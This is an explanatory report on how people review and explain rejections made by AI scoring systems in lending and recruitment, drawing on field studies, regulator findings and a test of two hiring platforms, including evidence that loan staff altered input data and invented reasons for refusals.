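# Human Review of Loan and Job Applications Rejected by AI

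## Where people enter AI decisions on loans and jobs

Banks and employers use software to score, rank or sort applicants. A lender's system estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and an employer's system estimates how well a CV, a test or a recorded interview fits a job. Some systems apply if-then rules that people wrote. Others use machine learning, in which a computer derives the scoring pattern from past cases. The organisation can treat the output as the decision, or it can have an employee, called the reviewer, confirm, change, escalate or explain it.

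Regulators and researchers often call such a person the "human in the loop", but the phrase has no settled meaning. *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) notes that computer scientists mostly use it for people who help to train a model, while regulators use it for people who intervene in a running system. The singular "human" is also misleading, because several employees may handle one application at different times and with different powers.

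Organisations want a reviewer to catch two kinds of mistake: wrongful rejections, which turn down people who would have repaid the loan or done the job well, and wrongful approvals, which accept people who will default or fail at the job. A bank will notice a default in its accounts, but it will probably never learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

### From data entry to the answer

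A loan application may start with a bank employee entering the applicant's income, debts and household costs. These data largely determine what the software can conclude, so whoever enters them affects the result. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a study from the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, describes front-desk staff who record the data, advise customers and help them avoid input errors. A credit bureau supplies a score, which the bank's system uses to estimate the risk of default. Clear cases get an immediate approval or rejection. In the German process that HIIG describes, a yellow signal sends unclear cases to a risk analyst. Someone then has to tell the customer the decision, and the customer may object and ask for another review.

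Before any of this happens, managers decide what range of risk counts as clear, which determines how many files analysts open.

A job application can pass several filters before anyone reads it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, some employers start with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. Software may then score CVs, written answers, interview transcripts, psychometric tests or behavioural games. In one of the ICO's examples, a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 early-career posts gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements.

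Applicants who score highly may go on to an interview with the hiring manager. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that applicants below the cut-off may be rejected before a recruiter can review their applications. In such a process, recruiters write the criteria, set the cut-off and read the applications that clear it. Whether anyone reads the rejected applications depends on the employer.

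### Four arrangements

What a reviewer can do about a rejection depends on how the organisation has arranged the work.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | What the person may change | What the person must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay role | The applicant's data, the outcome and sometimes a short list of reasons | The data entered, but not the decision | The outcome, to the applicant or a manager |
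| Recommendation open to override | A score, rank or proposed outcome, with the application | The outcome | The decision, as the person's own |
| Escalation of uncertain cases | The file, where the model gave no clear answer | The outcome in those cases | The judgement reached in those cases |
| Review on request | A past rejection and whatever the applicant adds | The rejection | The result of the second look, to the applicant |

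The clearest account of staff relaying an AI's loan decisions comes from one large German bank. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) draws on about 31 days of observation there and on interviews and conversations with 55 loan consultants and 15 customers, collected between 2019 and 2025. In 2017 the bank's management handed loan decisions to a machine-learning tool. Consultants had previously decided borderline cases themselves and could offer a loan at a higher interest rate. Now they entered the customer's data and clicked "make a decision". The tool returned either an approval with its conditions or a rejection with a page of bullet points. Consultants could not change the result, but they still had to explain it to the customer.

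Staff who receive a recommendation from the model can override it. A loan officer might learn of a recent pay rise that was missing from the file and approve an applicant the model had rejected. Reviewers' power to do this varies. HIIG's *Human in the loop* project distinguishes reviewers who can fully examine a prepared decision from those who can only make changes and those who must follow preset criteria.

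An outsider also can't tell much about how reviewers use a right to override just from knowing they have it. Rubber-stamping means confirming an output without examining it in a way that could have changed it, as when a recruiter confirms forty rejections without opening any of the CVs. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite other available evidence against it. For example, a loan officer reads payslips that contradict the model's income figure but lets the rejection stand anyway. The recruiter needs time and a reason to read the CVs, but more time may not help the loan officer, who has already read the payslips.

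The ICO suspects that some employers label a tool as decision support when it makes the decisions. *When the computer says no*, a commentary by the law firm Blake Morgan, gives an example from the ICO's guidance in which a hiring manager who merely shortlists the highest-scoring applicants adds no meaningful human involvement.

Escalation gives the analyst real power over a limited set of cases. How well it works depends on how accurately the model estimates its own uncertainty, because the analyst never sees wrong rejections made with high confidence. A bank can also combine arrangements. Front-desk staff in the HIIG study can see credit scores but have no authority over clear cases, so they only relay clear rejections and pass unclear files to someone who can decide.

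Review on request happens only if the applicant asks for it. People who do not know that software rejected them have little reason to ask for a human review, and the ICO found that most of the privacy information it examined was too vague to tell candidates how employers were using their data. Many employers did have ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision. Even a good procedure of this kind is a one-sided review, meaning that it covers only rejections or only approvals. In this case it covers only rejections, because successful applicants have no reason to appeal.

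### Why staff cannot see into the model

A model is opaque when the staff using it cannot see or follow how it gets from data to output. A loan consultant, for example, sees only a result and perhaps a few phrases about it. The model's developer may be able to inspect it quite well by reading its rules or weights, changing one field and rerunning the case, or looking up the data used to build it.

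*Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), a study of how human-resources managers interpret recruiting software, attributes opacity to a system's complexity or to proprietary constraints. Even a simple system comes with proprietary constraints when it is bought from a vendor. In a 2024 survey of 118 UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), nearly half of the firms using AI reported only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI applications in the survey, up from 17% in 2022.

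Even a simple system can be opaque to reviewers who have never been shown its rules. HIIG reports that credit checks still run mostly on fixed if-then rules and that adaptive AI is not yet in wide use, so the bank that Mayer and colleagues studied looks like an early case rather than a typical one. Yet some of the employees HIIG interviewed did not know whether their own system used rules or AI, or what its limits were.

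Written reasons do not necessarily help staff understand a rejection. One consultant told Mayer and colleagues about an applicant who was rejected despite having an above-average income and no debts. The tool's page gave the reason as an "unstable financial situation", and the consultant could not work out what that meant. The consultant was looking for a cause that a banker would recognise, but the model had found a statistical pattern.

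### Who gets the explanation

Lenders must often tell rejected applicants why they were turned down. United States law, for example, requires lenders to state the main reasons for a credit denial. Employers often do not have to give rejected candidates a comparable explanation.

The bank's consultants spoke to customers, while the recruiters whom Mayer and colleagues studied, at a consumer goods company with over 200,000 employees, spoke to senior managers. The recruiters used personality scores and graphs to present candidates selected by an AI tool. The managers had hiring expertise and dealt with the recruiters continually, so they could question a choice and return to it later. A loan customer typically had one conversation and much less knowledge. But the recruiters were explaining why the tool had picked someone, and questioning that choice does not in itself test the reasons for rejecting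 everyone else.

### What two recruitment platforms showed

In January and February 2026 the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, from the employer's side. It published the results in July as *Humanless Resources*. According to the report's *Technical Annex* (2026), two staff members applied for ten identical Legal Officer posts and ten identical Technologist posts, once with their own plain CV and once with one that ChatGPT had written to match the job advertisement.

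Recruiters using either platform saw a match score and a written summary comparing the candidate with the job advertisement. One Manatal summary listed two required criteria that the candidate met, listed experience in systems administration and project management as missing, and gave a match of 23%. Neither platform showed how it calculated the score from these findings.

On Talenteria, the same Legal Officer CV scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10 across identical posts. The testers later set the platform to reject scores below 6 and send those from 6 to 9 to interview, so the same CV would have been rejected for some posts and sent to interview for others. The platform also applied the cut-off inconsistently. All the Technologist applications should have failed it, but the platform filed only two as rejected, each with a score of 2.83, and did not reject others with the same score. On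 Manatal, adding a requirement for one of the United Nations languages raised a candidate's match from 60% to 70%, although the test CVs named no language qualifications.

Privacy International also tried Talenteria's "knockout" questions, which can disqualify an applicant at once. When asked about coding languages, the test candidate listed Rust, JavaScript, C++, Python and SQL. The platform rated the answer one star out of four and "No match", because it omitted Java and C# and included languages that weren't on the expected list. The ICO does not count a yes-or-no knockout question as a decision, since the software only applies a fixed rule. That reasoning is harder to apply when a model grades a free-text answer.

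At the time of the test, recruiters could watch the recorded AI interviews, read the transcripts and move candidates between folders by hand, but they could not edit the scores. When a recruiter overrode a rejection, the candidate therefore ended up in the accepted folder with a failing score, which the next recruiter to open the file might take for a mistake.

Talenteria (2026) replied that recruiters can now replace the match score with their own, and that the company has moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation of models to the GPT-5 family. It described knockout questions as a tool for strict eligibility requirements and pointed out that human recruiters may also weigh the same CV differently. Manatal did not respond. The test used free trials of two products and CVs from two people, and no working recruiter took part. It is decent evidence of what the screens offered in early 2026 and of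 how unstable the scores were, but it does not show how recruiters behave when using them.

### How common automation and review are

The available figures do not reveal how many rejected applicants had a person examine their case. Each counts something else.

Upstart (2026), whose AI models serve more than 100 US banks and credit unions, tells investors that more than 90% of loans are fully automated, with "no human intervention by Upstart". This is the company's own claim. It counts only loans, so it leaves out people who did not get one, and its wording does not rule out some action by the partner bank.

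The Bank of England and FCA survey is broader and older. The Bank's summary, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), found that 75% of firms were using AI. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* reports that 55% of AI applications involved some automated decision-making, and 24% of those were semi-autonomous. A semi-autonomous system makes a range of decisions alone but needs human oversight for critical or ambiguous ones, which is close to the escalation arrangement. Only 2% of applications were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. These percentages cover every use of AI in finance, so they can't be used as rates for credit decisions. The Bank and the FCA have since opened a 2026 survey, with results expected by the end of the year, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an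 eye on AI in financial services* (2026).

Privacy International repeats an estimate, linked to a 2025 World Economic Forum article, that 90% of employers use some automated system to prioritise, rank or deselect job candidates. That figure would include both employers whose recruiters read every ranked CV and employers whose software rejects people without human review. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, concludes that many employers engaged in automated recruitment are likely relying on decisions without meaningful human involvement, but it gives no percentage. Its evidence came from employers who volunteered to talk, and the ICO did not audit them.

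Many of those employers did not think they were making automated decisions. Organisations will probably make the same mistake in any survey that asks whether a person reviews their decisions, and report some rubber-stamping as review.

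## Re-checking the data after a rejection

A reviewer who wants to do more than confirm a rejection can start by re-checking the applicant's data after the model has given its output. This requires only the entries on the screen and their supporting documents, not an understanding of the model, so even staff in a relay role can do it.

### What a re-check can find

When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the reviewer can first compare the entries with the payslips and bank statements. Someone may have typed a monthly income of €2,900 as €2,090, or entered a yearly cost as a monthly one. Züger and colleagues name customers' input errors as a common barrier to a successful application.

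Data may also be missing. For example, an applicant may have left out a partner's income because the payslip was at home. If the software treats the empty field as zero, it will score the household as poorer than it is.

The reviewer needs to check the credit bureau's record separately, because the bank did not write it. The record may still list a debt that the applicant paid off months ago, or the bureau may have matched the application to another person with the same name. Checking the amounts will not reveal a mismatch, because they may all be correct for the other person, so the reviewer has to compare birth dates and former addresses. If the reviewer finds an error, the bureau still has to correct its own record, unless the bank lets someone decide the case by hand.

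Finally, the entries may all be correct but still mislead because the form has no field for a relevant fact. One banking expert told Züger and colleagues that online applications often have no free-text box, so a customer with an unusual situation has nowhere to describe it. The study gives no figures for how often any of these faults leads to a rejection.

A reviewer who only re-checks the data cannot find a fault in the model's logic. Suppose a model gives one debt-collection account so much weight that even a very high income makes no difference. The reviewer confirms that the account was real and the income is right, and finds nothing to correct. The rejection may still be wrong, but the reviewer would have to question the decision itself to see that, and would need the power to change it.

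### Green, yellow and red lights in German lending

Züger and colleagues studied German consumer loans of up to about €1 million through a roundtable with 13 experts, followed by 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, in jobs ranging from advising customers to auditing and IT. The others included debt counsellors, researchers, lawyers and staff of Schufa, the German credit bureau.

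The software uses three signals. Green means that front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red means that they should reject it. Yellow sends the file to a risk analyst, who can consider criteria that the software does not use and decide largely independently of it.

Yellow cases are therefore routinely checked again, but a red case is checked again only if a staff member notices that something is wrong and is allowed to act on it. Some staff are allowed to do so; several front-desk advisers described starting a manual process when the system would not accept accurate data.

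One expert recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave, which the expert had never expected the bank to make. An employee found the couple's situation understandable and processed the loan by hand. In another case, a man close to retirement had accepted a severance payment from his employer. His pension would start in exactly ten months, and the payment was easily enough to last until then. The software counted him as having no income. That entry was correct, so a search for typing errors would have found nothing. Someone had to know that the zero reflected only a short gap before his pension, which the severance payment would cover.

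Züger and colleagues conclude that full automation would most likely have produced inappropriate decisions in cases like these. That is a reasonable reading of the interviews, but the researchers did not compare the outcomes of manually approved and system-approved loans. The same discretion can also hurt customers. One adviser described colleagues who turned down a business customer with sound figures because the bank had once had a default in that sector.

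Some evidence suggests that people add most when they know things the form leaves out. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses loan records from a fintech company that lends to small businesses, where loan officers decide after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit beyond what the recommendation achieved when their decisions drew on soft information, which is knowledge that is hard to record as a number. They added less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. The study measured the lender's profit, which does not show how many wrongful rejections the officers corrected.

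The systems discussed in the German interviews were rule-based, although not all the staff knew it. The adviser who told the severance story called the software AI, but managers said it did not use machine learning.

If a fixed rule caused the rejection, a reviewer who knows the rule can go straight to the entry that triggered it. A machine-learning model may have combined dozens of entries, so that no single one explains the result. Staff who do not know which kind of system they have cannot tell whether to look for a single decisive entry.

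These lenders may also be more "rule-based" than German banks in general. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, says automated lending decisions are typically based on proven machine-learning techniques such as logistic regression, a formula whose weights come from past cases.

### Changing an entry after a red decision

Staff at one large German bank had no manual route for rejected applications. *What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) is based on 64 interviews from 2019, with 39 of the bank's loan consultants, 14 of its managers and 11 people at the company that supplied its lending tool. Mayer and colleagues probably wrote about the same bank later, since the two studies share an author and in both a learning tool took over the bank's loan decisions in 2017, so the studies should not count as two independent cases.

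The tool handled loans of up to $100,000. Before that, a consultant went through the customer's documents in person, and another department verified the information before the customer signed, which took weeks. With the tool, the decision came within minutes and the customer could sign straight away. The tool queried outside databases, including Schufa's, but for some entries it relied on what the consultant had typed.

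After large numbers of refugees arrived in Germany in 2015, repayment data indicated that people who had recently moved there were more likely to default. The supplier's management board then approved a rule that made the tool reject anyone who had lived in the country for less than six months. Re-checking the data would not help an applicant with a good salary who had lived there for five months, because it would only confirm that they fell short of the minimum.

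Some consultants changed the entry instead. One told Strich and colleagues that an applicant who had lived in Germany for less than a year would get a red decision, and that changing one year to two "easily tricks the system". Elsewhere, the study gives the threshold as six months. The consultant may have guessed wrong, since the bank's staff never saw the rules and had to guess them from results, or the criterion may have changed.

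The consultants who changed the data had made loan decisions themselves before the tool arrived. Strich and colleagues interpret the changes as an attempt to regain some influence. The consultants had no right to override the tool, so the data fields were the only part of the decision they could still change. One of them said it happened when a customer seemed nice. Even if the residence rule was too crude, changing the data is a poor way to fix it, because it benefits the customers a consultant happens to like.

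Newer consultants, many of whom had moved over from the service counter, reacted differently. One was glad to show the customer the rejection and end the discussion there. They could also ask the supplier questions by live chat or video, which some found easier than admitting to a colleague that they did not know something. So a customer's chance of having their data rechecked, or altered, may have depended on which consultant they saw. The study does not say how many consultants altered data or how often.

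The supplier noticed and introduced software to detect patterns of possible manipulation. Its former chief executive said that the company could see when a consultant changed the data after a red decision, though he knew that some of these changes only fixed mistakes. The company usually tolerated possible manipulation by a single consultant, but it responded when it found a cluster of cases in one branch. The bank, not the supplier, bore any losses from manipulated data.

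### Telling a correction from a manipulation

A log might contain four lines: residence one year, red decision, residence two years, green decision. A consultant who misread the date on a residence permit and then corrected it would leave this record, but so would one who invented the second year. The log shows the values and their order, but not whether the second value is true, which is the difference between the two cases.

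Looking for clusters helps the supplier decide where to investigate, but it doesn't solve the problem. A branch might show many changes because its staff are new, or because they find one field on the form confusing. A consultant who falsifies an entry twice a year would probably never stand out. Requiring a copy of the permit with each change would settle most cases, but the bank would lose some of the speed it bought the tool for.

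*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) has much better data on the same problem. It covers 242,011 consumer loan applications handled by 5,634 loan officers at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. The bank's software used financial and personal data to rate each application from 1 (the best) to 24, and automatically rejected any that rated worse than a cut-off. Officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the inputs and ask for a new rating, which the researchers call a scoring trial.

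The bank's official systems kept only the last trial. A separate risk-management system had stored every one of them, 442,255 in total, and loan officers were in general unaware of it. In one example from May 2009, an officer entered an application for €4,000 from a customer with €23,000 of existing liabilities and a monthly net income of €1,900. The rating came out at 12, and the cut-off was 11. The sequence continued as follows:

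1. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the liabilities to €10,000. The rating improved to 11, which was good enough.
2. The officer rejected the application by hand and changed the liabilities to €19,000. The rating fell below the cut-off again.
3. The officer put the liabilities back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

The first change alone might have been a correction, but the return to €10,000 shows that the officer was not just fixing an error. Berg and colleagues call this case particularly striking, and most files are less clear.

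Loan officers had a financial incentive to try again after a rejection. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of their fixed salary, depended on the volume and terms of the loans they made, regardless of defaults. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but left the officers' targets unchanged. Applications with a first rating of 12, which would previously have passed, then went through 0.83 more trials on average than before.

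Between the first and last trials, ratings improved by an average of 0.608 points for applications that failed the first trial, but by only 0.023 for those that passed it. Honest re-checks could produce a similar gap, although it looks suspicious. Mistakes that make an applicant look worse will be more common among rejected files, so someone who re-checks only rejections will mostly make corrections in the applicant's favour. An honest officer may also check files near the cut-off most carefully, because a small correction there can change the result. Mistakes that helped an applicant pass would go uncorrected, since nobody had a reason to look for them.

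Berg and colleagues therefore examined loan defaults. If officers were only correcting errors, the number of trials should have no systematic effect on defaults. They compared loans with the same final rating but different numbers of trials. After January 2009, among loans accepted right at the cut-off, 7.83% of those with one or two trials defaulted within a year, compared with 10.11% of those with more than two. Under the earlier cut-off, the rates were 7.09% and 12.15%. Away from the cut-off, they found no significant difference.

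Two further results support their reading. Default rates were higher when officers spent less time on each trial, as one would expect if they were manipulating the numbers rather than checking documents. Default rates were also higher when officers had reduced the customer's costs or liabilities. Leaving out a debt is easier than inventing an income, because a higher income must be documented.

This is strong evidence of manipulation, but it helps little in judging a single file. Nearly 90% of the loans accepted at the later cut-off after more than two trials did not default within the year, and a customer can repay a loan that was based on a false entry. The test also covers only loans that the bank made, so it cannot show how many rejected applicants had an uncorrected error in their file.

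Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) report in the published version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Low-performing officers did more of it towards the end of the year. The bank paid for volume, so its figures are a poor guide to how often staff manipulate data elsewhere. Strich and colleagues trace the changes at the bank they studied to lost authority rather than to bonuses. At both banks, staff could not override a rejection but could edit the data that led to it. Editing can then become an unofficial override, without the explanation that an official one might require.

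### Spotting wrong data and spotting wrong logic

What the screen shows may also affect whether a person notices a mistake. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this in an experiment for the FCA with 8,860 UK adults from Prolific, an online panel. The participants, who were members of the public and not bank staff, played loan applicants and had to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision in five invented cases. They knew the algorithm could make errors and earned money for correct answers.

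Two of the five decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful rejections, each with a different cause:

- **Wrong input data.** The algorithm's data showed a debt-collection account against the applicant, but the applicant's profile showed none.
- **Too much weight on one factor.** The algorithm looked only at debt-collection accounts. It ignored an income of £180,000 and the fact that the applicant was using just 11% of the available credit.
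- **A relevant factor left out.** The algorithm took no account of important information, including an income of £280,000.

Each participant saw one of four explanations. The first, which Belton and colleagues call data-centric, listed all the data available to the algorithm, with their sources and the average for past applicants, but did not show how the algorithm used them. The second listed only the factors the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule.

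| Cause of the wrongful rejection | Challenged it after the data-centric explanation | Change with factors only | Change with the combination | Change with the combination and the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input data | 92% | +2 points | +2 points | No difference |
| Too much weight on one factor | 77% | −6 points | −6 points | −18 points |
| A relevant factor left out | 51% | −11 points | −15 points | −20 points |

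Belton and colleagues say that the data-centric explanation helped participants challenge faulty logic but made them worse at identifying incorrect data. Both findings are statistically sound, but the harm was much smaller than the benefit. Participants were about 2 percentage points worse at spotting incorrect data, and only in comparison with two of the other three explanations. Their advantage in spotting faulty logic ranged from 6 to 20 points. Every participant received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether the data-centric version helped people or the other versions hindered them.

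Belton and colleagues suggest that the logic errors occur because people who can see how an algorithm works tend to check whether it followed its own logic and stop asking whether the logic is sensible. They present this as a hypothesis. It fits the poor results of the group that saw the exact rule, as well as the answers about confidence. Participants who saw more of the algorithm's workings were 4 to 6 points more likely to feel able to challenge a wrong decision, although their overall accuracy was 3 to 7 points lower.

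The 92% figure almost certainly overstates how well a bank employee would do. Participants were told to treat the applicant's profile as true, so they only had to notice that two entries on the page disagreed. A loan consultant has no such profile, and may have to find out whether a customer who denies a debt is right or the bureau record showing it is. However, a professional who knows lending might be better than the public at recognising that a rejection makes no sense. The experiment does not settle either point for bank staff.

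There is reason to test a reviewer's screen before relying on it, using both mistyped data and foolish rules. A screen that works well for catching mistyped data could still work badly for catching a foolish rule. A consultant in a relay role who spots a foolish rule can only report it, because there are no data errors to correct.

### Recruitment

None of these studies provides equivalent evidence from recruitment. The four that deal directly with re-checks and data errors are all about credit. Mayer and colleagues observed recruiters, but those recruiters were presenting candidates the software had picked. Privacy International's test of two platforms involved no working recruiters. Research on how recruiters re-check rejected candidates may well exist elsewhere, but the lending results cannot substitute for it.

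Some of the same faults could clearly occur in hiring. Software might misread the dates on a CV or garble an interview answer in a transcript. On the platforms that Privacy International tested, a recruiter could compare the transcript with the recording, which is a full re-check. But the platform that marked down a candidate's list of coding languages had recorded the list correctly. The fault was in how it graded the answer, so re-checking the data would not have found it.

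Manipulation would also be harder to catch in hiring by the method that Berg and colleagues used. A bank knows within a year which of its new borrowers have defaulted. To find out whether recruiters had improved some candidates' entries, an employer would have to compare how those people later performed in the job. It would have far fewer people to compare, and would have to rely on managers' opinions instead of missed payments.

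## How staff explain a rejection they did not decide

If a re-check finds nothing wrong with the data, someone still has to tell the applicant why they were rejected. An employee who made the decision can try to recall the reasons, but one who only relays the tool's decision has just its output, some knowledge of the trade and whatever the applicant says.

### Four kinds of stated reason

When a model rejects a loan application and the customer asks why, the consultant's answer may come from any of four sources, and the customer may not be able to tell which.

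| Kind of reason | What it rests on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the system | A record of the rule or factor that decided the case | A fixed rule rejects anyone with less than six months' residence, and the consultant reads it out |
| Approximation | A simplified account of what the model did | The software lists "income too low" for a result that came from dozens of entries |
| Guess | The speaker's idea of what usually causes rejections | The consultant can't make sense of the screen and supposes that there is an old unpaid debt |
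| Deliberate invention | Nothing that the speaker believes | The consultant mentions a new income threshold without any reason to think there is one |

A consultant who presents a guess as the reason for a decision is fabricating a reason, just as if they had deliberately invented it, because there is no evidence that it played a part. If the consultant says "it may be an old debt, but I can't see that from here", the customer knows it is a guess and can check.

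A consultant who makes up a reason, such as an old debt, can turn out to be right because old debts are a common cause of rejection. Faithfully repeating an approximate explanation can still give the applicant a badly wrong reason.

### A field study of three workplaces

The best evidence of what staff say in this position comes from Mayer and colleagues, three researchers who were each doing separate fieldwork on AI in expert work. They had not set out to study invented reasons, but when they compared notes, they noticed that staff at all three sites had to present AI decisions they could not easily overrule. The sites were the German bank, the consumer goods company, and a biotechnology company with about 3,000 employees, where a machine had taken over the sorting of seeds.

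Observation lasted about 31 days at the bank, 170 at the seed company and 180 among the recruiters. The bank provided the most interviews and informal conversations, with 70, compared with 23 at the seed company. For recruitment, the study's text gives 46, but its table lists 35 recruiters and 21 senior managers, a total of 56. The study's account of bank staff therefore relies more on what people said about their work, and less on watching them do it, than its account of the recruiters does.

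The researchers first coded their own material separately, then compared how staff used the tool's output and their own expertise when explaining a decision. The researchers call the patterns they found "explaining practices".

### What the bank's consultants told customers

Before the tool arrived, consultants made these decisions themselves, so they could give customers their own reasons for a refusal. They could usually point to something the customer would recognise, such as heavy existing debts, and some used charts or calculations. One told customers who could not afford a loan that a refusal was best for them, because the loan would lead them into a spiral of debt.

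After the tool took over, consultants had its page of bullet points to work from. Mayer and colleagues describe the page as a set of decision rules that approximate why the tool rejected the loan, so even a consultant who read it out word for word would have given only an approximate explanation.

Consultants often kept the page to themselves, for instance by not turning the screen towards the customer, and explained the result in their own terms. The researchers call this masking. Consultants were especially likely to look for another explanation when the page puzzled them. If the page listed low income as the reason but the consultant thought the customer earned more than average, the consultant might cite a new income threshold or a negative credit history instead. The researchers write that consultants "came up with their own generic explanations", based on common causes of past rejections.

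One consultant spoke openly about telling customers that inflation or changes in the currency market had led to new thresholds, and called this explanation "quite convenient". "How should the customer know?" the consultant asked, adding that one could always say the threshold protected the customer from taking on too much debt.

The consultants had a strong motive to hide how much they relied on technology. Customers had valued them for their expertise, and they feared that customers would now see them as people who typed in data. One said that staff depended more and more on technology but did not want to admit it to the customer, who needed to see that a personal consultant was still worth visiting.

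When staff replace the tool's reason with another, they can also hide evidence of an error. If the page gives low income as the reason but the customer earns well, someone may have typed the income incorrectly. The customer might spot the mistake in seconds if the consultant showed them the screen.

The researchers also watched a consultant tell a customer that the bank had turned down his application because of a problematic credit history. The customer was surprised and said he had no outstanding debts. The consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry he did not know about. The customer replied, "Mhm, okay, weird."

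Other customers were equally unconvinced but rarely argued. One said that the consultant probably knew best. Another planned to try a competitor. Most applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years, so the consultants seldom heard that their explanations had failed and saw no need to change them. By the last field visit in 2025, the bank's management worried that if consultants added little to either the decision or the explanation, customers might as well go to an online bank.

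### How far the evidence of invention goes

The study contains three pieces of evidence that consultants invented reasons, but none gives both the tool's reason and the consultant's substitute for a particular customer. The researchers' summary includes both reasons but describes only a general pattern. The remark about inflation shows that a consultant was willing to mislead people, but it does not describe a particular conversation. The credit-history refusal involved a real customer, but the study does not report the reason shown on the page.

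The consultant in that conversation could therefore have been reading a reason from the page, guessing at one or making one up. The consultant could even have been right, since people do not always know what a credit bureau has on file. To classify a stated reason with confidence, a researcher needs the tool's output, the words the customer heard and some evidence of what the staff member believed.

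Together, the three pieces are good evidence that some consultants at this bank made up reasons. They do not show how many consultants did this, or in what share of rejections.

One seed sorter in the study openly admitted making up reasons. The sorter said that you can't just tell managers that the model decided, so you mention colour or size, "even if that was not the reason from the model". Other sorters guessed, looking over a batch that the machine had marked as poor and naming a defect they could see without knowing whether the model had used it.

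The seed managers complained because "colour" did not tell them which country a batch would suit. The sorters then studied the machine's images and ran small projects comparing features in them with how the seeds later grew. They could do this because they dealt with the same managers every week and could find out what had happened to the seeds. A loan consultant rarely gets regular feedback from the same people or learns how a decision turned out.

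### What the recruiters showed managers

At the consumer goods company, recruiters put the tool's output on their slides. The company had introduced the tool in mid-2018 to predict candidates' suitability from statistical links between personality traits and employees' performance. Recruiters saw the predictions on a dashboard and clicked a "filter out" button to reject candidates according to a preset threshold. They no longer saw CVs or motivation letters, so they had little information for giving their own reasons.

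Besides the personality scores, the tool gave recruiters a word cloud of each successful candidate's traits. One recruiter had "no clue why these traits were chosen" and could not tell whether they were the candidate's strongest or weakest. Recruiters used the word clouds anyway. In one briefing, a recruiter told a senior manager that a candidate had a "super good AI score", then pointed to the word cloud to show that the candidate was assertive but modest.

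Mayer and colleagues call this showcasing and attribute it to the recruiters' weak position. Senior managers thought they knew better than recruiters who would succeed in their departments, and they often dismissed the recruiters' choices. The recruiters' performance appraisals depended partly on how many of their candidates passed the interview. Managers found it harder to dismiss a number from a machine than a recruiter's opinion.

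It worked for a while, until managers started asking what the scores meant. One asked whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad, and the recruiter said it was low. The manager asked why, and explained that the scores were hard to understand without a reference point.

At the end of 2019 the recruiters began a four-month project with the tool's developers to produce a better report. The recruiters wrote a description for each score and chose groups of high- and low-performing employees for comparison. They also had the report highlight traits on which a candidate did unusually well or badly and include interview questions about them. Managers liked the new report, and some told candidates in interviews that the AI had given them a low score for openness to experience, then asked for an example of a time they had left their comfort zone.

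The study does not describe any recruiter inventing a reason. However, a manager would have taken the comments in the new report for the tool's findings, although recruiters had written the descriptions and selected the comparison groups. The recruiters wanted to give that impression because their own judgement carried less weight. The report also compared candidates with current employees without explaining why the model had let them through, so it would not have told a rejected candidate the reason for the decision.

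All these briefings were about candidates who had passed, so they reveal nothing about what recruiters told the people they had filtered out.

Mayer and colleagues attribute the differences between the workplaces to two conditions. Staff hid the output from listeners who respected their expertise and showed it to listeners who doubted them. They improved their explanations when they met the same listeners repeatedly. This explanation is plausible, but the workplaces also differed in their tools, their industries and why listeners needed the answer, and three cases are too few to separate these influences. None of the three workplaces had staff who met sceptical listeners only once, as a call-centre employee does when phoning an applicant who distrusts the bank.

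### Staff who could not explain the refusal

The less experienced consultants whom Strich and colleagues interviewed in 2019 referred rejected customers to the system, especially if the customer objected. The tool also generated a guideline with explanations and recommendations. One newer consultant went through it as written with customers so that they would "at least have the feeling" of good advice.

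This approach failed when the guideline did not satisfy the customer. One newer consultant admitted having trouble with some rejections: "I can't convincingly explain why it's not possible to grant a loan." A more experienced colleague claimed that newcomers did not know how to explain a rejection because they did not know what the tool evaluated. This colleague said experienced staff could take a closer look.

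But the supplier kept the tool's rules from everyone at the bank, so the experienced consultants knew more about lending but no more about this model. Their knowledge would have helped them give customers a fluent, plausible answer, and it may have made them more confident in a guess.

The interviews document only that consultants have difficulty explaining refusals. They do not show whether a consultant who cannot explain one says so, reads out the guideline again or makes up a reason.

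The bank in these interviews is very likely the one that Mayer and colleagues studied. The two studies share an author, and both report a 2017 launch, about 135,000 employees and fieldwork that began in January 2019. The later study does not confirm the match, and the earlier one uses a pseudonym for the bank. If the banks are the same, some of the 39 consultants in the first study may also be among the 55 in the second. The bank evidence would then come from a single group, though habits may well have varied across its roughly 900 institutions and more than 9,000 branches.

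If the findings come from a single bank, some of its staff hid the tool's reasons while others were glad to show them. Those who hid them may have been mostly the experienced consultants, who had the most status to lose. The 2025 study does not break down its findings by experience, so it does not show whether this is true.

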